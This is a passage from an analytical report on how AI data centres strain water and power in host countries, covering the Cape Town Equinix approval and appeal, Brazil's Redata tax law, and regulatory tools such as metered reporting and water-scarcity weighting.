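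The state is probably right about reservoir levels. Removing 1% of demand would barely raise a reservoir during a drought, just as closing the Microsoft affiliate's well would barely slow the decline of the aquifer in Querétaro. But the 1% figure has limits that matter to people near the sites. It counts only operating centres, not those under construction. It is a share of the state's average output, although data centres cluster in the south and depend on the treatment plants and pipes there. It also measures the amount the state has approved, although EconoTimes describes it as the amount the centres use. Metered use could be lower, or higher if a site exceeded its allowance.

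In October 2026 a Malaysian federal minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, told parliament that states sometimes approve data centres without considering how much water is available (Alhadjri, 2026, *Johari warns states against overcommitting water for data centres*). Malaysia's constitution gives the states control of land and rivers, while electricity is a federal matter. The federal government can therefore warn states about water but has more direct power over the electricity supply. It is unclear how many sites, and of what kind, it has turned away on electricity grounds.

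Residents' protests at the southern tip did little to bring about the cut in water. Most centres operating by November 2026 must have obtained planning permission before the protests began. The state restricted water for its own reasons, and the protests may matter more for the sites it has yet to approve.

### Cape Town approves a site without figures

Barcelona is an informal settlement in Gugulethu, a township near Cape Town's airport, where many people carry their water home in containers. Across the road, the American company Equinix may build one or two data centres on the King Air Industria industrial estate. The plans allow for more than 120,000 square metres of buildings. The appeal puts the size at 174 megavolt-amperes (a little under 174 MW), while TechCentral's *Activists challenge 160MW Cape Town data centre project* (2026) gives 160 MW. That is more than 8% of the city's peak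 electricity demand.

The rezoning application drew objections in April 2026 from the Housing Assembly, a social movement that represents more than 20 communities in the Western Cape, and Foxglove, a British non-profit that campaigns against abuses by technology companies. The application omitted the buildings' water and electricity use, diesel emissions, noise and the combined effect of two large sites side by side. In a Daily Maverick (2026) article, the objectors write that when they asked about water, they were told the developer would confirm the figure after approval.

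The figures may be missing partly because the applicant was the landowner, King David Country Club (Kretzmann, 2026, *Two giant data centres get initial green light from Cape Town tribunal*). Equinix says it has bought the land, has not yet submitted a site development plan, and will be fully transparent when it does. A landowner applying to rezone a plot may not know how a future occupant will cool its servers. But the tribunal was creating a new "data centre" category of land use for the site, and it could have asked for a maximum, as the Chilean authorities had for Cerrillos.

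Cape Town's Municipal Planning Tribunal approved the application on 14 July 2026. It cited a "positive economic impact", including jobs, though the objectors say the tribunal had no report to support this. Mohammad Amir Anwar, a lecturer at the University of Edinburgh, roughly estimates that the project would create 120 direct jobs during construction and 40 afterwards. One tribunal member voted against the application, saying, "I do not have enough information to make an important decision such as this."

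The objectors appealed in August, arguing that the tribunal treated the matter as a simple rezoning, lacked critical information and never consulted the nearby communities (Broughton 2026, *Activists appeal Cape Town data centre approval*). They had seen Equinix's response to their objection only a few days before the hearing, after an access-to-information request. The appeal automatically suspends the approval until the city's Planning Appeals Authority decides. At a public meeting in late September, the Bishop Lavis community leader Michael Hoffmeester said the little information residents had received was too technical to explain to his neighbours (Scott 2026, *We were never consulted*). Press reports in late October still described the data centre as a possibility.

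The dispute has also reached the South African Human Rights Commission, which is asking whether the country's rules for data centres meet its constitutional obligations. Civil rights groups want a halt to new construction until there is an investigation into the use of water, land and electricity (Fortune, 2026). Equinix replies that people misunderstand how data centres use water (Cape Business News, 2026).

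### Where the 4.4 billion litres come from

AFP's report from Barcelona in October 2026 helped spread a figure of 4.4 billion litres of water a year. In the version published by the Paraguayan newspaper ABC Color, *La expansión de los centros de datos alarma a comunidades sin agua* (2026), the summary says the industry can consume more than that. A reader would take this as a figure for all of South Africa's data centres.

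The original estimate of 4.4 billion litres comes from Foxglove's *Data Centres and Human Rights in South Africa* (2026), which five organisations submitted to the Human Rights Commission in August. It covers only the Equinix site and multiplies 174 MW by 25.5 million litres per megawatt, the same rate that Syed and colleagues quote. That rate would give almost 13 billion litres for the roughly 500 MW that the submission counts nationwide.

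The submission presents the figure of 4.4 billion litres as an estimate of what the site would use with ordinary evaporative cooling, but the inputs to the estimate are on the high side. The rate of 25.5 million litres per megawatt per year equals 2.9 litres per kilowatt-hour. That is above the highest result in Zhang and colleagues' simulation (2.63, in a hot, dry climate), although Cape Town's climate is mild. The calculation also assumes that the site would run at full electrical capacity all year, and it mixes withdrawal with consumption. Foxglove's press release for the submission, *Civil society calls on Human Rights Commission to investigate*, describes the 4.4 billion litres as consumption but adds that 80% would evaporate. On that basis, the site would consume about 3.5 billion litres and return the rest as salty wastewater.

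The table compares the objectors' figure with the simulation's median results for a site that draws 160 MW, including 148 MW for its computers.

| Assumption | Water per year |
|---|---|
| Foxglove: 25.5 million litres per MW, 174 MW | 4.4 billion litres |
| Simulation, sprays on above 1 °C | 1.6 billion litres |
| Simulation, sprays on above 20 °C | 480 million litres |
| Simulation, sprays on above 30 °C | 34 million litres |

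These medians come from 57 cities around the world, so they are only a guide to Cape Town. The true figure could be a third of the objectors' estimate or less than a hundredth of it, and only Equinix can say which. The submission rightly says that the authorities should test any claim that the site will use a closed loop.

The 4.4 billion litres come to about 12 million a day, a little over 1% of Cape Town's normal use. The submission compares this with the annual use of 18,000 households, or about 670 litres a day per household. Poor South African households are entitled to 6,000 free litres a month, and 4.4 billion litres would supply that amount to about 61,000 of them for a year. People who share a communal tap in Barcelona are closer to these poorer households, and they remember 2018, when Cape Town came within weeks of switching off most of its taps.

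### Who could have said no

| | Visakhapatnam | Johor | Cape Town |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who could refuse** | State clearance authority, courts | State government, for land and water | City tribunal, then the city's appeals authority |
| **Main test** | Size of the buildings and the plot | Technical evaluation of each request for water | Land use |
| **Public objection** | No hearing required for buildings | Street protests | Written objection, hearing and appeal |
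| **Position in late 2026** | Under construction, with court challenges | 19 centres operating on 29% of the water requested | Approval suspended |

None of the objectors had yet changed the size, design or location of a project by late 2026. The only measurable change came from Johor's state government. Its officials had an advantage because they were deciding on a quantity of water and could grant part of it. The authorities in Andhra Pradesh and Cape Town were deciding whether a certain kind of building could stand on a plot, and approval leaves the choice of cooling to the developer unless the authority attaches conditions.

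Objectors in Visakhapatnam have the hardest task because they had no right to a hearing under the building entry, their state government wants the project, and each month of earthworks strengthens Google's argument that it is too late to move it. A court could still limit water use or require a wider strip of undisturbed land beside the sanctuary. The Chilean court's ruling in the Cerrillos case was effective largely because it came before Google had built anything.

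The Cape Town appeal could still affect the design, because Equinix has not yet submitted one. The appeals authority could send the application back for figures on water and power without rejecting a data centre in principle. If it upholds the approval, the objectors may be able to challenge the project again over its diesel tanks. South African law does not list data centres among the activities that need environmental authorisation, but it does list fuel storage, and it requires a full impact study above 500 cubic metres. A 160 MW site would need about 900 cubic metres of diesel to run its generators for one day.

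## What do host countries get in return?

Cape Town's planning tribunal approved the Equinix site partly for its economic benefits, although one lecturer roughly estimated that it would create 40 permanent jobs. Other governments have offered data centre companies large tax breaks in the hope of gaining investment, jobs and an AI industry of their own. Brazil passed such a law in September 2026. A month earlier, Mexico's president said that her country did not need to host computing for the rest of the world.

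### The case for hosting

Supporters usually cite investment first. In August 2026 Brazilian business associations and cross-party groups of legislators, the Frentes Parlamentares (2026), urged Congress to pass the tax law. They cited a United Nations estimate that data centres made up a fifth of the value of new "greenfield" investment projects, which are built on empty sites. LatinAmerican Post's *Latin America's Data Center Gold Rush Tests Water, Power, Sovereignty* (2026) lists $5 billion from Amazon in Mexico and $2.7 billion from Microsoft in Brazil. Such sums are hard to compare because they cover different periods. In Chile, Microsoft announced $3.3 billion over three years, or $1.1 billion a year, while Amazon announced $4 billion over 15 years, or about $270 million a year.

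Data centres also employ builders and electricians, pay network charges and sign the long power contracts that help wind farms to borrow. Users nearby get faster responses. AbraCloud, the Brazilian cloud industry's association, argues in its *Carta Aberta ao Congresso Nacional* (2026) that science, industry and services already depend on advanced computing, so a country without it will fall behind. The government has made a similar case. *Nota Técnica* (2025), by the law professors Torres and Piscitelli, summarises the government's official reasons as competitiveness, technological leadership and "digital sovereignty", which roughly means control over the data, computers and software that a country relies on.

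### What $10 billion buys at Pecém

The first phase of TikTok's data centre at Pecém will cost about US$10 billion for 200 MW, or about $50 million per megawatt. According to Syed and colleagues, a $300 million US government investment in Africa Data Centres, which rents out space for other companies' servers, created 31.3 MW of capacity and roughly 100 direct jobs. That comes to about $9.6 million per megawatt and about $3 million per job.

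Computers probably explain most of the difference, because tenants of a company like Africa Data Centres generally bring their own servers, while the Pecém total appears to include them. If the buildings, power supply and cooling cost about the same per megawatt in both places, they account for around $2 billion at Pecém. The other $8 billion would pay for computing equipment, which Brazil mostly imports. Only about a fifth of the headline investment could then reach Brazilian builders and suppliers, and less if the chillers and transformers also come from abroad.

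Staffing at other sites gives a rough idea of how many people would work at Pecém after it opens. At the Africa Data Centres ratio of 3.2 jobs per megawatt, Pecém would need 640 people for 200 MW, with $16 million of investment per job. At the ratio in the Cape Town estimate (40 jobs for 160 MW), it would need 50, with $200 million per job. The real number is probably in between, because small sites need more staff per megawatt than large ones and 50 people seems too few for 20 server halls.

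Construction employs more people than operation, but for a shorter time. Applying the Cape Town ratio to Pecém gives only 150 builders, which looks too low for a site of that size. If 3,000 people worked on the site for two years, they would do 6,000 person-years of work, as much as 300 permanent staff would do in 20 years. Building the data centre may therefore provide Ceará with as much employment as running it for its whole operating life.

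### Redata, Brazil's tax regime

Redata, Brazil's Special Taxation Regime for Data Centre Services, suspends several federal taxes on data centre equipment: the import tax, the tax on industrial products (IPI), and PIS and Cofins, two contributions that companies pay on sales and imports. CETAD (2026), the research centre of Brazil's tax authority, noted that the regime covers both AI and traditional data centres. A company pays none of these taxes when it buys a server. Once it has installed the server and met the conditions, the suspension becomes a permanent zero rate, as the law firm BMA explains.

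The government first created Redata in September 2025 through a provisional measure, a decree that takes effect at once but lapses unless Congress approves it. Congress let it lapse. José Guimarães, a deputy from Ceará and then the government's leader in the lower house, refiled the text as a bill, and Cid Gomes, another politician from Ceará, steered it through the Senate. It became Law 15.504 on 16 September 2026, according to *Sancionada lei de incentivo para a instalação de data centers* (Senado Federal, 2026). *Redata* (Abel, 2026) reports that the government hopes to unlock more than US$30 billion of projects.

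Companies have to give something in return:

- **Local capacity.** They must reserve at least 10% of the computing capacity they install for the Brazilian market. The 2025 version lowered this by a fifth, to 8%, in the North, Northeast and Central-West, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie.
- **Research.** Under the same version, they had to spend 2% of the value of the equipment on research and development in Brazil.
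- **Water.** The law firm Machado Meyer wrote that the refiled bill kept the original limit of 0.05 litres per kilowatt-hour. For 100 MW of computing, that is about 44,000 cubic metres a year, 4% of what the median site in Zhang and colleagues' simulation evaporates.
- **Energy.** The original text required clean or renewable power. The final one accepts "renewable or low-emission" sources, which BMA (2026) reads as leaving room for natural gas.

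Critics have called the environmental safeguards in Brazil's data centre bill vague and raised concerns about the effects on Indigenous and other traditional communities, according to MLex's *Brazil approves data center bill with tax incentives for foreign firms* (2026).

Brazil's law giving tax breaks to data centres is in force, but companies could not yet claim the benefits in late November 2026. The Brazilian Report's *Brazil's data center tax break is stuck in Brasília* (2026) explains that the regime needs a decree, which was on hold until President Lula made a decision about gas. A member of the government said in C-Level Folha's *Discussão sobre gás natural atrasa benefícios fiscais para data centers* (2026) that the ministries had agreed on which energy sources to allow.

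The delay matters because most of the relief is about to expire. The import tax suspension lasts five years, but relief from PIS, Cofins and IPI ends on 31 December 2026, when a wider tax reform begins to replace those taxes. BMA saw no plan to extend Redata to the new taxes. *Antes de sanção, MDIC avisou que Redata teria efeitos limitados* (Ghirotto, Pupo and Fafá, 2026) reports that the industry ministry had warned of this problem before Lula signed the law.

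Brazil's government estimated that Redata would cost R$5.2 billion in 2026 and R$1 billion in each of the next two years. Unless companies have held back a year's worth of purchases for December, the government will forgo far less revenue than it estimated for 2026. It will also have given investors much less than they lobbied for.

### Forgone tax per job

If taxes would have come to 10% of the $8 billion spent on equipment at Pecém, the government might give up roughly $800 million. This estimate doesn't depend on Redata, because Omnia's site is in an export zone, where a separate law already lets companies import equipment with federal taxes suspended.

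| Staffing ratio | Permanent jobs at 200 MW | Investment per job | Forgone tax per job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Africa Data Centres | 640 | $16 million | $1.3 million |
| Cape Town estimate | 50 | $200 million | $16 million |

At a tax rate of 20%, the figures in the last column double. Even in the better case, $1.3 million would pay a $20,000 salary for more than 60 years.

The comparison is unfair if ByteDance would otherwise have built in another country, because Brazil would then have neither the tax on the servers nor the jobs. The exemption costs the treasury money only for projects that would have come anyway. Governments cannot observe which projects those are, and companies have an incentive to say they would have gone elsewhere. Brazil's northeastern wind power, cheap land and undersea cables would attract some investment without a tax break, but imported chips make up so much of the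 cost that a 10% tax on them could easily change where a company builds.

Permanent jobs may also be the wrong measure of what a host country gains. If the operator at Pecém used Redata and the 2% research rule applied, it would have to spend $160 million on Brazilian research and development. Wages for 640 staff at $20,000 a year come to less than $13 million, so the research spending would equal about 12 years of wages. The benefit would depend on who received the money, and the company could easily spend it on work it would have funded anyway.

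The town that hosts a data centre has a weaker claim on the proceeds. Brazilian municipalities rely heavily on a tax on services, but federal law exempts exported services. Caucaia may therefore collect little from a data centre that serves only users abroad, even though the noise, traffic and pumping from wells occur there.

### Argentina's offer

Argentina offers broader incentives than Brazil. A 2024 law created the RIGI, a regime for large investments that is open to technology projects of at least $200 million. It cuts the corporate income tax from 35% to 25%, removes import duties on capital goods, and promises that the tax and currency rules will not worsen for 30 years. Investors can take disputes with the state to international arbitration. Unlike Brazil's Redata, the RIGI does not require data centres to reserve computing capacity for domestic users.

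In October 2025, OpenAI and the Argentine company Sur Energy said they intended to spend $25 billion on a data centre in Patagonia, the largest AI project announced in Argentina. President Javier Milei's government promised to make the country a global centre for AI. The companies had not finalised the site, according to D+C's *How AI firms are appropriating Latin America's resources*. Neuquén, the Patagonian province where the magazine says OpenAI plans to build, is running short of water.

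By August 2026 Argentina still had no confirmed investment, according to TeleSemana's *Mexico no quiere convertirse en el centro de datos del mundo* (2026). It does have ordinary data centres, with about 8% of the Latin American market. Generous terms evidently weren't enough to get an AI campus built within a year of the announcement, although two years is a short time to judge a 30-year promise. Argentina may also earn money from AI data centres without hosting them, since Abel reports that gas from its Vaca Muerta field could supply those in Brazil.

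In Diario Jornada's *Generalizado rechazo a la construcción de data centers* (2026), Argentine critics say that data centres create few jobs and that promised investments are hard to trace. They also say that investors are looking south because of opposition in the United States and Europe, and expect fewer legal obstacles in poorer regions.

### Data centres or data colonies?

Rodrigo Ardissom de Souza, a researcher at the Mexican university CIDE, thinks the number of jobs is a secondary question. A large data centre cannot operate without permits, water rights and a grid connection, all of which the state controls. *Data centres or data colonies?* (Ardissom de Souza, 2025) argues that a government that uses these powers only to attract investment becomes more dependent on foreign companies and ends up with more buildings and megawatts but less capability of its own.

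Ardissom de Souza applied this to the first version of Redata and asked for conditions that would bring the host country lasting benefits. Companies would have to share technology, train public employees and compete with a public provider. The final law does not include a public provider, but its research rule serves the same aim to a small extent.

Pecém is the clearest Brazilian example of what worries him. ByteDance says the site will not serve users in Brazil, so Ceará would supply the land and power while the videos, advertising income and AI models would belong to a company in China. Under Redata's rule for the Northeast, a 200 MW site would have to reserve about 16 MW, the size of a conventional data centre, for Brazilians. Machado Meyer says companies can spend more on research instead, so a site built purely for export could still qualify for Redata.

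The colonial comparison also fits some of the diplomacy. In May 2025 the American secretary of state, Marco Rubio, told senators that the United States should discuss investing in countries with enough energy for AI, and mentioned Paraguay's surplus hydropower. Unlike colonies, however, host governments can refuse, and Brazil, Chile and Johor have rejected or reduced requests for power or water. Countries also export electricity indirectly, through products such as aluminium, and few people object if the price is fair. The comparison is strongest where a government sells water and power cheaply and also forgoes tax revenue.

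Hosting data centres gives a country less control than supporters of digital sovereignty often suggest. A Brazilian judge can send police to a server in Ceará more easily than to one in Virginia. But US law lets the authorities there order American companies to hand over data they store abroad, and US licensing rules for advanced chips have already held up a loan to Omnia. A foreign-owned data centre may also do no computing that its host country needs.

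### How much computing does sovereignty require?

Some governments want to own the computing. Syed and colleagues count more than $200 billion of "sovereign AI" commitments in the Global South between 2024 and 2026, and estimate the environmental impact. They modelled the same cluster of 1,024 Nvidia H100 chips in four countries. They multiplied its electricity use by published rates of water use for evaporative cooling, and separately by the carbon emissions per unit of electricity on each national grid.

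| Country | Water per year (million litres) | CO₂ per year (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|
| United Arab Emirates | 34.3 | 9,624 |
| Bangladesh | 32.0 | 14,330 |
| India | 22.9 | 13,795 |
| Kenya | 13.7 | 1,964 |

One paper concludes that no country can at once have the most control over AI, the least environmental damage, and affordable water and power for its citizens. It calls this a trilemma and advises poorer countries to adapt small existing models instead of training large ones. Adapting a model on eight chips for a week takes 1.7 megawatt-hours of electricity, while training one on 25,000 chips for 90 days takes 68,850.

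The advice is sound, but Syed and colleagues' own results weaken their claim that the trilemma is not an engineering problem awaiting a technical fix. In their model, immersion cooling, in which the servers sit in a bath of liquid, cuts water use in the Emirates by 98%, to 0.57 million litres. Moving the cluster from Bangladesh to Kenya cuts emissions by 86%. Some of their comparisons are also misleading. They write that the 25.5 million litres a 1 MW site can use in a year would cover the daily needs of 300,000 people, but it would do so for only one day. Spread over the year, the same water would supply about 820 people.

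The paper's scoring of sovereignty is also doubtful. It defines sovereignty to include freedom to operate the computers and adapt the models, and says that the Emirates "maximizes" it. But OpenAI, Oracle and Nvidia, all American companies, back the country's planned 5,000 MW campus.

The model's cluster is small, drawing 1.31 MW, or at most 2.35 MW with cooling and other equipment. India's public AI programme has deployed 34,381 chips. If all of them drew as much power as an H100, they would need about 44 MW for computing. Google's campus at Visakhapatnam is due to start at about 1,000 MW. India's total needs are far larger than 44 MW, because Indians also use commercial AI services and ordinary cloud computing. But a government can run a substantial research programme of its own without hosting a campus the size of Google's, and the need for national control does not justify one.

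### Sheinbaum's answer

President Claudia Sheinbaum made a similar distinction at her press conference on 18 August 2026. She said Mexico needs data centres to make progress in AI, but does not have to host them for other parts of the world, because they use so much energy and water. Tribuna's *México no debe ser centro de datos del mundo* (2026) reports that she was answering a question about power problems that had reportedly held up investment in Querétaro. She wanted data centres to follow a plan based on the country's needs. According to TeleSemana, she also said they bring a lot of growth but "very little employment".

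Her government had not sounded so cautious less than a year earlier, when it presented CloudHQ's plan for a 900 MW campus in Querétaro. The campus would have more than three times the data centre capacity operating in all of Mexico in April 2026.

MexDC, the association headed by Adriana Rivera, responded by telling TeleSemana and the news agency EFE that the data centre industry could attract up to $18 billion of investment by 2030 and contribute more than 5% of national output. Rivera also put the digital economy linked to data centres at more than $73.5 billion. Mexico's economy produces somewhat less than $2 trillion a year, so 5% would be more than $90 billion a year, several times the investment expected over four years. The 5% figure makes sense only if it counts online shops, banks and other businesses that use the servers, and many of those would carry on if the servers were in Texas.

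*Este empresario le dijo que "no" a la construcción de un centro* (De Luna, 2026) puts planned investment much higher, at $82.5 billion. The industry's supporters also warn that power shortages could send projects to Brazil, Chile or Colombia (Guarneros Olmos, 2026, *México puede perder la carrera de los data centers*). Sheinbaum's argument rebuts that warning only for sites that serve foreigners. If a data centre for Mexican hospitals or banks moved to Chile, Mexico would lose speed and legal control as well as investment.

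Mexico also earns money from AI by exporting computing equipment. These exports rose by 144.8% in 2025 to $85.4 billion, according to *Del chip al data center* (Torres, 2026). The industry depends on Asian components and keeps only a small part of the value, but assembling servers employs far more people per megawatt than running them.

### What else the water and power could do

What a host country gives up also depends on who would otherwise have used the resources. For water, that is often farmers. At the simulation's median rate, a 100 MW site evaporates about a million cubic metres a year, enough to irrigate roughly 180 hectares of maize at 6,000 cubic metres per hectare. That is the area of a few farms, and a data centre could afford to pay much more for the water than a farmer could. The trade looks worse when the water would otherwise have gone to households that get it only three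 days a week.

Electricity is the larger sacrifice where the grid is full. A car plant that draws 30 MW might employ 3,000 people, or 100 per megawatt, while a data centre employs about three per megawatt at best. In Querétaro, factories and data centres wait for the same substations, so each megawatt that goes to servers may mean many fewer jobs. De Luna reports that Bruno Martínez, head of the industrial developer Kampus Desarrollos, turned down a data centre project partly because of its water and energy demands. The state government has been more receptive. D+C cites the "Big Tech's Invisible Hand" investigation, which found that by 2025 the state's development ministry had approved 20 data centre projects, although a local environmental agency had advised against any new approvals that involved water use.

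Host countries give up much less when a data centre uses power that would otherwise go to waste, such as Ceará's surplus wind or the steam released at night in Kenya. In the hours when it runs on that surplus, even a few dozen jobs and some network charges are a gain.

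## Which rules could limit the strain on water and power?

A government has the most power over a data centre before approving it, when it can still refuse land, water, electricity or a tax break. Governments and campaigners have tried or proposed eight kinds of rule. Each needs a specific number and an office with the power to enforce it, and developers can get round most of them.

### Rules that apply before approval

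A screening threshold works best when it measures what people are worried about. Chile's thresholds measure diesel and cables, and since Decree 17/2025 they have let much larger sites avoid review than before. A threshold of, say, 20 MW or 200,000 litres on the peak day would send a data centre to environmental review because of its power and water use. The environmental authority usually relies on the developer's own figures to enforce the threshold, so a developer can understate the load or split a campus into phases that each fall below it. Developers could evade Ceará's law, which classes data centres by size, in the same way. They tend to ask the network company for more megawatts than they need, but they would want to declare fewer to the environmental authority. If the law used one figure for both, a developer that understated its load would get too little power.

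In a cumulative assessment, a basin authority works out how much water it can spare in a dry year, subtracts what existing users take, and deducts each new permit from the remainder. Akinade and colleagues cite an analysis in which one 250 MW data centre in Phoenix, Arizona, would take about 43% of the river water available in a drought. If each site were assessed separately, any number of them could be approved, but three would together take 128%. Even under a cumulative assessment, a developer can still apply early to reserve a large share, or build just across the basin boundary. Nobody adds up the demand from the 34 sites planned in Chile. In Spain, Fundación Renovables (2026), a renewable energy foundation, criticises a draft decree on data centres for having no way to assess their combined effect on water, energy and land. Brazil's grid operator now does the equivalent for electricity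 by studying all connection requests together.

A temporary pause stops new approvals while a government writes rules. Governor Kathy Hochul ordered a one-year pause on large data centres in New York state on 14 July 2026. By May, data centre requests to the state's grid operator had reached almost 12,000 MW, according to TeleSemana's *¿Límite a la nube?* (2026). The permit office can enforce a pause by issuing no permits. Developers can avoid it by applying before it starts, expanding a site that already has a permit, or moving to a neighbouring state or country, as many did when Singapore stopped approving data centres. Environmental groups have asked for a pause in Querétaro.

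### Rules that apply while a site runs

Metered public reporting, in which a utility or water authority reads a meter at each site and publishes the daily volume from each source, would have answered many of the questions in Querétaro and Batam. Publishing volumes matters because companies prefer to report ratios. Akinade and colleagues point out that an operator that runs its computers harder can improve its water usage effectiveness (WUE) while using more water in total, and can pick a flattering season to report. A company can also publish an average for all its sites or claim that the figures are trade secrets. The Uruguayan ministry made that claim on Google's behalf until two courts ruled against it. Querétaro's first public figures are due in 2027. In Spain, the market regulator CNMC describes reporting duties that would also cover refrigerants and the jobs a site creates.

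A permit can also specify where the water comes from. Johor is steering data centres towards recycled water, Batam's authorities have ordered desalination plants, and Southern Nevada has banned evaporative cooling in new developments. Akinade and colleagues report that Amazon's cloud business uses recycled water at 24 data centre locations, so requiring it is practical where a treatment works is close enough. The water supplier can enforce the requirement by closing a valve. But a site that keeps a drinking-water connection as a backup will need it most on the hottest days, so the permit should also limit how much drinking water the site uses per day. In Cerrillos, Google has promised air cooling, but no condition stops it from using its wells.

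Some legislators would restrict where data centres are built as well as where their water comes from. A Brazilian bill from October 2025 would limit data centres in water-scarce areas and on Indigenous lands, and make them use recycled or other non-drinking water first, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Bill regulating water consumption by data centres to preserve water sovereignty*. In Uruguay, Senator Sebastián da Silva filed a bill on 22 October 2026 to ban new data centres over two aquifers, The Rio Times' *Uruguay Bill Would Ban Aquifer Data Centres* (2026) reports. The government had announced its preliminary deal with Solaria only days earlier.

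Connection terms can make a large customer pay for the capacity it reserves, even if it doesn't use it. Brazil requires a deposit for this, and its grid operator can reassign the capacity of a bidder that doesn't pay. In *The Infrastructure Equation*, Rogers, Ota and colleagues (2026) warn that households in the American state of Georgia may pay for part of the equipment that data centres need unless regulators set clear standards. Companies can avoid some charges by owning a share of a power station, or by splitting a load into several connections if the terms apply only above a certain size. In *Data centers en Querétaro tendrán sistemas propios de energía*, Conde (2026) reports that data centres in Querétaro will connect to the national grid but are building a separate electrical system alongside the existing one. The separate system protects other customers if the companies also pay for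 any reinforcement further up the line.

Rogers and colleagues also suggest water prices that rise with use, and limits on use during droughts. The limits would probably reduce the strain more, because a company that wanted the water would hardly notice the price. Even at $5 per cubic metre, a 100 MW site that evaporates water at the simulation's median rate would pay about $5.3 million a year, or about 0.1% of what 100 MW of buildings and computers costs at Pecém.

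Tax breaks and loans let a government or lender set conditions that a permit doesn't. Brazil's Redata limits water use to 0.05 litres per kilowatt-hour, and a company that breaks the conditions can lose the tax relief. The limit is strict over a year, but a 100 MW site could use up its whole annual allowance in 12 days of full evaporative cooling, when demand on the waterworks is highest, so the rule needs a daily limit too. Companies can also decline the benefit. Omnia's site at Pecém can get similar relief through the export zone, without Redata's conditions. Lenders can withhold money at any stage, as Omnia's banks did over American chip licences, but a technology company that pays in cash avoids their conditions.

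### Pledges to replace water

Several technology companies have promised to become "water positive", which means returning more water than they consume, usually by paying for projects such as leak repairs, wetland restoration or more efficient irrigation. Normally no outside body enforces the promise, and the company itself chooses the projects and calculates how much water they return. Akinade and colleagues find that companies report the results over such wide areas that nobody can tell whether the water returns to the place where they used it, or in the same season.

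Leak repair is the most promising kind of project, because it can return water to the same pipes the data centre draws from. Suppose a town's waterworks sends out 20 million litres a day and loses a fifth of it. A company that pays to halve the leaks saves 2 million litres a day. If its 100 MW site sprays water for cooling only above 20 °C, it uses about 890,000 litres a day on average, so the company can truthfully claim to have replaced more than twice what it took. But on a day that never cools below 20 °C, the site uses 3.6 million litres, leaving the town with 1.6 million litres less than it had before the site and the repairs. A useful pledge would therefore name the aquifer or network to be replenished and cover the site's use on the peak day.

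MexDC's plan to offset its members' water use in Mexico is still under discussion. Akinade and colleagues found no peer-reviewed study in which savings from AI tools, such as those that find leaks, had made up for a nearby data centre's use.

### Auditing a site's local impact

*Beyond PUE* (Sultana and Ahmed, 2026) proposed a Local-Impact Audit Framework in September. An independent auditor with access to a data centre's meters would score the site every three months. Power usage effectiveness (PUE), by contrast, is the same for a building that drains a failing aquifer and an identical one that uses treated wastewater.

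The framework gives a site between 0 and 100 points in five categories. Water counts for 25% of the total and covers the volume, the source, the permit limit and the share returned as wastewater. Energy efficiency, which includes PUE, counts for 20%, and carbon emissions and renewable power together count for 20%. Another 20% goes to local disclosure and impact, such as nearby groundwater levels, complaints and the accuracy of public reports. Compliance with permits counts for only 15%, because a company can take the maximum its permit allows and still have a clean record.

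The auditor then gives water more weight in dry regions and caps the score at 40 if a major violation is unresolved. The auditor publishes the score with the trend over the past year, and grades the underlying data from level 0 (nothing public) to level 4 (an auditor can read the meters). Level 1 is a company's forecast with nothing to enforce it, which would include Google's promise about its Cerrillos wells.

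A site that scores 90 for energy, 50 for water, 80 for carbon, 100 for compliance and 50 for disclosure would have a total of 71.5. Sultana and Ahmed give no formula for dry regions, but if the auditor raised the weight of water to 45% and shrank the others in proportion, the total would fall to about 66. A major violation would cap it at 40, and neither change would affect the site's PUE.

The total can still hide a serious problem, because a site with zero for water and full marks elsewhere would get 75 under the basic weights. A permit office would do better to look at the water score separately. The framework also leaves out the water that power stations use, and nobody has yet tested its weights against metered data.

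Sultana and Ahmed tried it on three sites in Illinois and could not complete a verified score for any from public records. The best documented was Meta's data centre in DeKalb, where the city meters water use and limits it to about 757,000 litres a day, but does not publish the readings. In Yorkville, the water forecast for one campus fell from about 1.9 million litres a day to 161,000 after several revisions and a change to air cooling. The city will charge penalties if the campus uses more than about 270,000 litres on any day. That condition makes the forecast partly binding, and Ceará could have attached a similar one at Pecém, where the well permits allow far more water than the developer forecast.

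### Weighting water by scarcity

Researchers already have a standard way to weight water by local scarcity, called AWARE (Available WAter REmaining). It is based on how much water is left in a region after people and ecosystems have taken what they need. According to openLCA, a software project for environmental accounting, a factor of 1 means a region has as much water left per unit of area as the world average, and a factor of 10 means it has a tenth as much. Factors run from 0.1 to 100. The European Commission uses AWARE in its method for product footprints, according to *GreenDirector* (2026), and Seitfudem, Berger and colleagues updated it with newer data in *The updated and improved method for water scarcity impact assessment in LCA*.

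To get a site's weighted use, multiply the water it consumes by the local factor. The factors in this example are invented:

| Site | Water consumed per year | Factor | Weighted use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wet basin | 1,000,000 m³ | 0.5 | 500,000 |
| Dry basin | 1,000,000 m³ | 20 | 20,000,000 |
| Dry basin, after a 90% cut | 100,000 m³ | 20 | 2,000,000 |

The first two sites use the same volume of water, but the dry-basin site's use counts 40 times as much once scarcity is included. Even after a 90% cut, that site ranks worse than the one in the wet basin. It would have to use less than 25,000 cubic metres to rank better. The gap between real sites can be wider. Akinade and colleagues cite a withdrawal of 14 million litres a day that would be 0.05% of what the Missouri River can spare in a drought and 104% of what Arizona's Salt River can.

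Desert data centres don't always rank worst when water use is weighted by local scarcity. In *Not All Water Consumption Is Equal*, Wu, Hua and Ding (2025) multiplied the estimated water use of Google's American data centres by the ratio of demand to supply in each basin. Sites in Georgia and the Carolinas, where water is moderately scarce, scored worse than sites in Texas and Nevada because they used so much more water.

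The method can also change the ranking. If demand in a basin rises from 80% to 95% of the available water, the ratio that Wu and colleagues use rises by less than a fifth, but the AWARE factor quadruples because the remaining water falls to a quarter of what it was. Unless a regulator chooses the method in advance, each side will choose the one that suits it.

The time of year and the electricity supply matter too. *GreenDirector* recommends monthly factors because yearly ones badly understate the impact of summer water use in Mediterranean climates, which central Chile shares. *Balancing Bits and Drops* (Talukder, Bin Rahim and colleagues, 2026) applied monthly factors to 4,147 American data centres and found that about 30% face the maximum factor of 100 in at least one month. It also traced the water used by power stations and found that dry cooling was mainly worthwhile in very dry regions,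 and only if it did not use much extra electricity. A ban on evaporative cooling therefore suits Querétaro better than a rainy city whose power stations are in a dry basin.

### Would strict rules drive investment away?

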